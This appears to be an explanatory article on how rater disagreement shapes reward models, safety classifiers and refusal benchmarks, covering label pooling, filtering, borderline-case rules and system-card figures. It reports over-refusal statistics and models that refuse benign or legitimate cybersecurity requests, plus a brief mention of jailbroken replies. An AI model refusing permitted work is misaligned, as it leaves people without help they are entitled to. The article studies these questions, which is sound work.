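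The third model predicts both an average and a spread for each reply, and learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred their choice. It detected disagreement better without losing accuracy. Its score of 0.615 still means that, given one contested pair and one agreed pair, it puts them in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. When Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model with the simpler loss from *Distributional Preference Learning*, which ignores ties and preference strength, accuracy dropped to 53.3% on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2.

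*Distributional Preference Learning* also describes a test on harm using Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others chose the reply that didn't go along with a harmful request. A single score has to blend the two aims. The distributional model predicted more uncertainty where the aims conflicted, as they do in many jailbreaks. Penalizing replies with a wide spread of predicted scores greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred a jailbroken reply. But the two groups of raters were asked different questions, so the result doesn't show that the method would find two groups who answer the same question differently.

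### Choosing which comparisons to keep

Developers can also handle disagreement by discarding contested pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected at OpenAI. In that data, 22 raters split evenly on one pair and all chose the same summary on another.

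Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest rater agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture, and a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. The mixture did best, ahead of the high-agreement set. The low-agreement set was clearly the worst, as expected when many labels are close to a coin toss.

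Their explanation is that raters agree most when one summary is obviously bad, for example because it is ungrammatical. A model trained only on such pairs learns to spot bad grammar but not the finer differences between two decent summaries.

The mixture did not do better on every measure, though. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The mixture gave a higher rank correlation for relevance (0.74, against 0.51 with the high-agreement set) but a lower one for factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75), so a developer worried about false claims would have preferred the high-agreement labels.

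They also used each reward model to train a small summarizer, and again the mixture did best and the low-agreement set did worst. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a crude measure of quality that counts overlapping words between a summary and a reference, and none of their tests measured harm.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested harmlessness in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, using Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. They trained a reward model on all the training pairs and measured the gap between its scores for the two replies in each pair. They then dropped the pairs with the smallest gaps, trained a new reward model on the rest, and used it to train a chatbot. GPT-4 judged whether the chatbot's reply was better than the one the original rater had chosen. The table gives the chatbots' win rates on harmlessness.

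| Chatbot | Before this training | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 43.0% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 43.0% | 85.9% | 89.1% | 93.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.4% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 84.4% |

The filtered sets contained only 40% to 60% of the pairs. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Filtering raised the harmlessness win rate from 58.8% to 68.2%.

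These are large improvements, but the table reports each method's best result across the several subset sizes Lin and colleagues tried. For two of the three chatbots, a random subset also beat the full data, by 8.6 points for Mistral. Throwing away labels at random shouldn't help that much, so picking the best of several runs probably inflated the results. The filter still beat random selection for all three chatbots and at nearly every subset size.

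Lin and colleagues argue that the filter reduces an error in the loss. A single label treats a 70–30 pair like a unanimous one, and this error shrinks if the developer keeps only pairs on which nearly everyone would agree. The argument works if each label is the majority's choice. But the labels in this dataset are mostly one person's choice, so over many 70–30 pairs about 30% of the labels would go the other way, and the average loss would be right without any filtering. A better explanation for the improvement is that the filter removes noisy labels.

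The filter also uses a reward model's scores, not people's votes, so it doesn't necessarily remove the pairs that people dispute. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 matched the original label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest score gaps, and less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. Some of the labels on the small-gap pairs may be mistakes, but GPT-4 and the reward model may also judge harm in a similar way that differs from the raters'.

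Performance fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half the data. They suspect the reward model then learned an oversimplified preference. Gooding and Mansoor found something similar with summaries.

### Merging ratings five ways

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of pooling in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They merged the same ratings in five ways and measured how toxic the resulting models were. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged 1,761 replies to prompts about gender. About three people rated each reply for toxicity on a five-point scale, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of the replies.

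Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version of the labels. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies, and its scores agreed with expert judgments 85% of the time.

| Labels used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

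Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and they take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. The result for averages complicates that conclusion, because averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating even though it also leaves only one label per reply, with no record of how raters split.

In both successful methods, every rating affects the outcome. If three people rate a reply 1, 1 and 5, the majority vote is 1 and the third rating has no influence, while the average rounds to 2. If they rate it 3, 4 and 5, there is no majority. The experiment is therefore good evidence against majority voting on a five-point scale, but weaker evidence that a model needs to know how people split.

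The models trained on unanimously rated replies may have done poorly mainly because they had much less training data, rather than because the raters agreed. Only about 260 of the replies had unanimous ratings.

The choice of raters also made a difference. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, about half the difference between averaging and majority voting.

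Lower toxicity is also a limited measure of success. A model that refused every request would score very well on it, and it doesn't show whether outvoted raters would find the new replies acceptable.

*RE-PO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It estimates how reliable each rater is, much as Dawid-Skene does, and gives less reliable raters less weight in training. On the votes of MultiPref's 227 raters, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.7% to 41.1%, and a Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. AlpacaEval uses a model rater to compare replies with those of a reference model. Developers probably couldn't get the same effect by screening raters by background, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the raters' inconsistency.

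AlpacaEval measures general quality, so these gains don't show that discounting dissenters makes a model less harmful. Like Dawid-Skene, the method can treat raters with unusual but consistent standards as unreliable, and a test with a single judge can't show whether the model now serves people with such standards worse.

### Hate speech classifiers

Classifying hate speech is closer to judging harm, although the texts are social media posts rather than chatbot replies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts in which three raters labeled each post hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on almost half of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disputed posts had votes only for "hateful" and "offensive", so the raters agreed that the post was bad but disagreed about how bad it was.

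The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One learned from majority verdicts, one learned from soft labels, and the third made a separate prediction for each of 106 raters and averaged the results.

| | Majority verdicts | Soft labels | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
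| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on posts split between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Soft labels did not significantly change accuracy on disputed posts. Predicting each rater's label separately lowered it, and accuracy fell from 45% to 25% on disputed posts that the majority had called offensive.

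The improvement was in how confident the model was when it was wrong. On posts split between hateful and offensive, the model trained on majority verdicts averaged 71% confidence in its wrong answers, while the separate-rater model averaged 50%. Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as better calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Lower confidence would help a developer decide which posts to send to a person. But the comparison covers only errors, and averaging 106 predictions tends to lower confidence on correct answers too.

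The accuracy figures also depend on the majority label that the study questions, because a prediction counted as correct only if it matched that label. A rater chosen at random from the three for each post would score 100% on unanimous posts and, on average, 67% on posts with a two-to-one vote. Part of the drop from 80% to 58% therefore comes from the test. The test also gives a model no credit for predicting exactly how raters split. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with the votes of new raters would be a fairer test of soft labels.

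Raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlighted words overlapped by more than half in 58% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same things but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful, although three votes per post aren't enough to show whether each rater would use the same threshold again.

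Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to change how they collect labels, because changing how models learn from them didn't work. That is a lot to conclude from one dataset and one small model. They are more careful about chatbots, where they only hypothesize that reward models have the same problem and leave the testing to others.

### How wrong test labels distort scores

Test scores can mislead even when every item has a correct answer. Suppose a safety classifier is right on a share a of responses, and the test labels are wrong on a share e. If the two kinds of error are independent, the calculation is the same as for agreement between two raters:

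measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A classifier that is right 90% of the time, tested on labels that are wrong 20% of the time, scores 74% (72% where both are right plus 2% where both are wrong). A perfect classifier would score only 80%. Improving the classifier from 90% to 95% raises its score by three points instead of five. If the developer relabels the test and halves the label errors, the same 90% classifier scores 82%.

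The distortion is worse when harmful responses are rare. In the earlier example, where 2% of responses are harmful and each rater is wrong 3% of the time, only about 40% of one rater's "harmful" labels are correct. A perfect classifier tested against those labels would appear to miss about 60% of the harmful responses.

Independent errors still leave the better classifier with the higher expected score, but shared errors can reverse the order. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that has learned to repeat every mistake in them is right only 80% of the time, but it scores 100% and beats one that is right 90% of the time. This is a danger when the same kind of vote produces both the training and test labels, as with LaMDA.

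Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined an open-source reward model that had trained on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Its scores matched the human choice on 74% of the pairs, up from 57% for an earlier version that hadn't trained on them. By the formula, the 74% could come from a model that is right 74% of the time and flawless labels, or from a model that is right 90% of the time and labels that are wrong 20% of the time. (The formula is only a rough guide here, because the model had trained on the same labels and may have learned some of their errors.)

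Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs. It agreed with the human choice 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model had done so, but only 34% of the time when neither had. This suggests that many of the labels in the second group are mistakes, or at least choices that few other people would make. It could also mean that the models share a standard that differs from the raters'. Only new human judgments of those pairs could show which explanation is right.

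Replacing human test labels with a model rater's verdicts creates another problem, because the model rater often picks a winner where people disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model rater picked a winner on 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed. On prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data where people had disagreed and one reply complied while the other refused, it chose the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

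Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts their method ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's model rater preferred compliance every time. A model trained to refuse whenever any group objected would therefore lose points on these prompts. They recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. That would be fairer to cautious models, but developers would then need a separate test of how a model handles requests that people disagree about.

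## How borderline cases are decided

People still send chatbots divisive prompts that have been removed from a test. A developer who trains on labels therefore has to label such cases or leave them out, and the usual labeling methods can produce opposite labels from the same votes.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a character would pick the lock on an office door, and the chatbot describes the tools and how they work. Five raters judge the reply. Two call it harmful because a burglar could use it, two call it not harmful because any library has the same information, and the fifth is unsure.

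### One reply under eight rules

| Rule | Label for the reply | Refusals of legitimate requests | Missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None until someone breaks the tie | Fewer if ties count as harmless | More if ties count as harmless |
| Most raters must say "not harmful" | Harmful | More | Fewer |
| Any "harmful" vote decides | Harmful | Most | Fewest |
| Discard the case | None | Hard to predict | Hard to predict |
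| Discuss until all agree | Either | Depends on who persuades whom | Depends on who persuades whom |
| Ask an expert | Either | Depends on the expert | Depends on the expert |
| Write a new ruling | Harmless, if the ruling allows general explanations | Fewer on all similar requests | More, if burglars pose as novelists |
| Soft label | 0.5 | Depends on a later cut-off | Depends on a later cut-off |

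No answer has three of the five votes, so a majority vote gives no label until the developer decides how to label a tie. The reply is harmless if the rule requires most raters to call it harmful before it counts as harmful, and harmful if the rule requires most raters to call it safe before it counts as safe. LaMDA's developers used the second, stricter rule, so a "maybe" counted against the response. With five raters, the two rules give different labels only when someone is unsure.

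Labeling a reply harmful whenever at least one rater votes that way catches nearly all harmful replies, but it also mislabels many harmless ones. Suppose three raters each wrongly flag 20% of harmless replies and miss 20% of harmful ones, with independent errors. This rule would then miss about 1% of harmful replies and wrongly flag about 49% of harmless ones.

| Five raters label a reply harmful if | Harmless replies labeled harmful | Harmful replies labeled harmless |
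|---|---|---|
| At least one says so | 67% | 0.03% |
| At least three say so | 6% | 6% |
| All five say so | 0.03% | 67% |

Under the single-vote rule, one rater is enough to label a reply harmful, so the rule gets stricter as more raters take part. With ten raters, it would label 89% of harmless replies harmful, and a model trained on those labels would probably refuse many harmless requests from novelists.

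If the developer discards the reply, as Anthropic did in 2022 with its raters' weakest preferences, the model has to learn from clearer cases how to respond to the novelist. The developer can't tell from the discarded votes whether the model will learn more from harmless crime stories or from burglars' requests.

A discussion may end in agreement only because some raters defer to the most confident one. Adjudication by an expert is quicker, but the label depends on which expert is chosen. A locksmith, a police officer and a crime editor could all have relevant knowledge and still disagree.

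A new written ruling might allow general explanations of lockpicking but forbid help with a particular lock that the user may have no right to open. Cisco's researchers added rulings like this to their category rules. A ruling makes the labels on similar cases consistent, but if it is wrong, raters repeat the same mistake every time they apply it, whereas mistakes in separate votes partly cancel out.

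The soft label is 0.5 if the developer ignores the unsure vote or counts it as half a vote for each side, and 0.4 if "unsure" counts as "not harmful". Both are above the 20% cut-off from the earlier example, where a harmful answer was four times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, so the chatbot would refuse.

### Leaving out the hard cases

Dropping borderline cases can make training data less noisy. But if developers also drop them when they check the labels, the labels will look more reliable than they are.

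To check the refusal labels in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three of the researchers labeled 50 replies as refusals or not, and a panel of three model raters matched their majority on 45. All five mismatches were among the 11 replies on which the researchers had split two to one, so the panel matched the majority on only six of those, about as often as a coin toss would. Dropping the disputed replies would have raised the reported agreement from 90% to 100%.

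*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger check, in which three people labeled replies to 450 prompts. They disagreed on about 11% of the replies. The classifier WildGuard matched the human label on 96.3% of the replies where all three people agreed, but on only 89.5% of all the replies. These figures imply that WildGuard matched the majority label on only about a third of the disputed replies, apparently because it tended to call them refusals.

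The researchers conclude that WildGuard is at least as consistent with the human labels as people are with each other, since it matched the labels on 96.3% of replies, while any two of the three people agreed on 89.7% to 95.3%. But the range for people includes disputed replies, while the 96.3% covers only replies on which all three people agreed, so their agreement with each other on those replies is 100% by definition.

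Measuring agreement after raters discuss their differences also inflates the figure. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 replies, then talk through the other 20 and settle them all. Their agreement is now 100%, but two new raters with the same instructions would still disagree on about 20. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the 100% isn't evidence of that, because the raters would have reached the same figure if one had always given in.

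*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for unsafe content in the reasoning and answers of models that handle images. Three safety experts separately labeled 50 examples and discussed them until they agreed on every ambiguous case. Xiang and colleagues then measured a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 among the experts on examples to which three model raters had each given a different label.

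If the experts had just agreed on labels for those same examples, kappa should have been close to 1, so the examples were probably mostly new to them. In that case, 0.74 is a good result on difficult material. But the three experts had practiced together, and an expert who had only read the instructions would probably agree with them less often.

The model raters had an easier test, on 150 random examples. Their majority label matched the experts' label 97.06% of the time, excluding examples on which the three models gave three different labels. Xiang and colleagues also report 95.3% accuracy for the 150 examples, so the exclusion probably made only a small difference.

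The models' votes also determined how each example was used in training. The detector learned first from 4,625 examples with unanimous votes, then from 4,950 with two-to-one votes, through comparisons that treated the majority's analysis as correct and the minority's as incorrect. Experts labeled only the 287 examples on which all three models differed. This saves a lot of expert time, but half of the training data was labeled by a split vote among models. When the trained detector later disagreed with some of those labels, a fourth model decided which was right.

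### Relabeling difficult prompts

Developers can instead concentrate people's time on the hard cases. *Paved with True Intents* describes AIMS, a set of 1,275 difficult prompts from the WildGuardMix safety dataset that people relabeled. An appendix describes them as prompts that a strong safety classifier got wrong, but according to the detailed account of the selection, the researchers trained three small classifiers and chose prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. This method selects prompts the classifiers were unsure about, whether or not they classified them correctly.

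Six university students wrote a sentence about what each user wanted and then chose one of four labels: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The scale has no neutral point, so the unsure rater in the lock example would have had to choose a side, breaking the tie three to two. The researchers later merged the four labels into two, which removed the distinction between uncertain and certain ratings.

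Students could also flag a prompt for removal if it was too ambiguous or they didn't want to label it. The researchers removed 222 of the 1,946 annotations (11.4%), mostly because of these flags. The reported kappa of 0.55 therefore probably leaves out some of the hardest judgments.

The students' new labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of prompts, but the students also disagreed with each other. If the two labels were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students disagreed on about 22% of prompts. A second student would therefore have changed nearly as many of the first student's labels as the students changed in the original dataset.

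Some of the changes follow a pattern that suggests real correction. Among prompts that WildGuardMix marks as adversarial, which often disguise what the user wants, the students changed 18.7% from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% among the rest.

To find out whether the new labels were better for training, the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. They measured the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the model flags):

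F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 on other safety tests rose from 0.800 to 0.811 with the new labels, and to 0.822 when the model also learned from the students' descriptions of what users wanted. An improvement of 0.011 could easily be chance, since the 95% intervals reported for two other models trained on AIMS are each about 0.023 wide. The tests may also contain too few borderline prompts to show much benefit from labeling such prompts better.

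Most of the new labels are also one person's judgment, because only 225 of the 1,275 prompts had more than one annotation. One example in the paper, a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back, is labeled "completely harmful", though a second student might well have disagreed.

### Agreement before adjudication

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report agreement on borderline cases more informatively. They tested AI agents that operate phone apps for a user. In one case, a user asks for a song, but downloading it requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user first, and the unsafe one is to tap "subscribe". Raters use a third label if the agent does neither, for instance if it taps somewhere irrelevant.

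In a study by Tang and colleagues, two experts labeled 198 actions without seeing each other's labels or knowing which model produced each action. The researchers calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputes, and they separated the borderline sample from the representative one.

| Sample | Actions | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.781 |
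| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.748 |

Surprisingly, the experts disagreed only slightly more about the borderline actions than about the others. With only 40 borderline actions, however, the 95% interval for kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so the experts may have been considerably less consistent than they appear in the table. Also, the actions researchers expect to be borderline aren't necessarily the ones raters disagree about.

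Without the third label, raters could choose only "harmful" or "harmless", and they would have to call an agent harmless whenever it failed to do anything relevant. AutoGLM 9B, for example, took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases and the safe action in only 19.0%, but it would be labeled harmless in 90.5%.

The experts' labels also depended on a written protocol for what an agent may do without asking the user again. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues kept the agents' actions the same but replaced the strict protocol with one they call minimal. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's actions labeled unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%, so the labels on at least 26.5% of its actions changed. By comparison, two experts applying the same protocol disagreed on about 14% of actions. As with Cisco's category rules, the choice of rule can affect labels more than who applies it.

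### A label for the middle

Some developers add a label for borderline cases. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team that can label a text "Controversial" when its safety could reasonably depend on context or policy. Users choose between a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The classifier would probably label the lock reply to the novelist "Controversial", so the mode would determine whether it was treated as safe.

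The setting also affects test scores, because benchmarks label borderline cases differently. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode matches the labels better. Qwen's developers calculated the classifier's average score using whichever mode did better on each benchmark. Someone who must choose a mode before seeing the labels should expect a lower score.

*FlexGuard* (2026) uses a finer scale, with five levels of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A strict service allows only benign content, a moderate one also allows low-severity content, and a loose one allows everything below high. Only the loose service would allow the lock reply if its severity is moderate, but the moderate service would allow it too if its severity is low.

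This lets services with different policies use the same labels, but people still have to agree on the level, and a five-level scale has four boundaries to dispute, compared with one for a two-way label. For FlexGuard's benchmark, a language model proposed a category and a level with its reasons, and six trained annotators reviewed the proposals. This raised their speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. They agreed with the model on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. Since people tend to accept plausible suggestions from a machine, the annotators might have agreed with it less if they had labeled the items before seeing its proposals.

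A middle label can make raters look more consistent without deciding whether a reply is safe. For *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators used a scale that ended at 10 and were told to give doubtful cases a 5 or 6. If all five raters gave the lock reply a 5, they would agree perfectly, although none of them would have decided whether it was safe. The project took a second look at cases when raters disagreed, so a case that everyone found equally doubtful might not get one.

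### Labels in tests of over-refusal

If developers decide borderline cases strictly, the model may refuse requests that deserve an answer, which is called over-refusal. To test for it, developers need to know which prompts deserve an answer and whether the model refused them.

People often disagree about whether a harmless reply counts as a refusal. This was the most common disagreement among the 17 raters in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. It accounted for over half of the disagreements about Claude Sonnet 3.5, which refused more often than the other three models. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's replies and 0.818 for GPT-4o's.

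The researchers attribute Claude's lower figure to its refusals, which is plausible if they counted a refusal as a separate rating when they calculated alpha. If they didn't, the figure may be lower because only about 11% of Claude's replies were harmful, and alpha tends to fall when one label is rare. In either case, the disputed replies are harmless, so the disagreement doesn't affect a harmlessness label, although it would determine whether the model passes a test of over-refusal.

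A narrower question can remove most of this disagreement. For *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people read 500 replies that a model rater had labeled refusals and judged whether each contained a substantive answer. They agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss's kappa = 0.976), and the majority found an answer in 136 (27.2%). These cases were clear to people, but the model rater had mistaken long, hedged replies for refusals. After the researchers corrected for such errors, their estimate of the performance one small model, FANAR-1.9B, lost from safety training fell from 20.5% to 1.9%.

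Test designers often avoid a vote on how to label prompts by writing ones whose label they consider obvious. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts written by hand, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also contains 200 clearly unsafe prompts, made by changing a few words in the safe ones, for instance by replacing the process with a person. A model that answers everything passes on the safe prompts but fails on the unsafe ones, while a model that refuses whenever it sees the word "kill" fails on safe prompts like the Python one.

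These pairs are a good test of whether a model understands the request, but they are less useful for studying borderline cases, which the researchers tried to exclude. A similar pair built on the word "pick" might be how to pick a ripe melon and how to pick a neighbor's lock. The novelist's request falls between the two.

Some XSTest prompts are safe but sensitive, and judges sometimes call them unsafe. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute these verdicts to excessive caution or ambiguous wording rather than to errors in XSTest's labels. They disputed several labels in another benchmark, JailJudge, but they trust XSTest more because its prompts were designed to be safe in context. That design doesn't guarantee that everyone would read a prompt the same way.

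Writing prompts by hand is slow, so *OVERT* (2025), a test for image generators, relies on labels from Google's Gemini. People checked 200 of the prompts labeled unsafe and judged nine (4.5%) to be safe. That error rate is low, but a random check mostly measures performance on ordinary prompts. If nearly all nine errors came from borderline prompts, Gemini could be unreliable on those.

The choice of prompts also affects refusal rates. OVERT tried a second source of prompts but rejected it, partly because the image generator Imagen-3 refused those prompts less often. Rejecting it made the test harder, which is useful for comparing models, but the test's refusal rates will exaggerate how often ordinary users meet unnecessary refusals.

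Raters for *FalseReject* (2025) judged the refusal rather than the harm. They answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether a blanket refusal could miss a chance to help, and whether it would be better to answer for safe contexts and explain which uses are unsafe. A rater who thinks the lock reply is harmful might still prefer a partial answer to a flat refusal, so these questions could produce agreement where a question about harm did not. But it's hard to say no when asked whether a refusal "could" miss a chance to help, so the wording probably pushes raters toward finding over-refusal.

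### Ambiguous requests in system cards

Anthropic's system cards report results for harmful and benign requests separately. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on harmful requests and refused 0.23% of benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of benign requests, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.13%. Most of Opus 4.5's refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking. The scores are so close to perfect that the tests probably contained few requests people would disagree about.

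For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic added experimental, harder sets of harmful and benign requests to its evaluations. It also tested requests with ambiguous context separately, as it had for earlier models. In its election tests for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic counts "borderline" replies as well as failed ones, so a doubtful reply doesn't have to be marked as a pass or a fail.

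The cards also show that fewer missed harms can mean more refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in tests, but also refused more legitimate ones.

For its newest models, Anthropic decides some borderline cases partly by who is asking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Anthropic set its safeguards to block some benign or borderline cybersecurity requests because it wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted.

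Vetting users provides information that raters usually lack. Two raters who disagree about a request for help with a virus sample might agree if they knew the request came from a hospital laboratory. But vetting works only for groups that a developer can identify and is willing to check. Anthropic has verification programs for life sciences and cybersecurity, but neither would help it determine whether someone asking about burglary is a novelist or a burglar.
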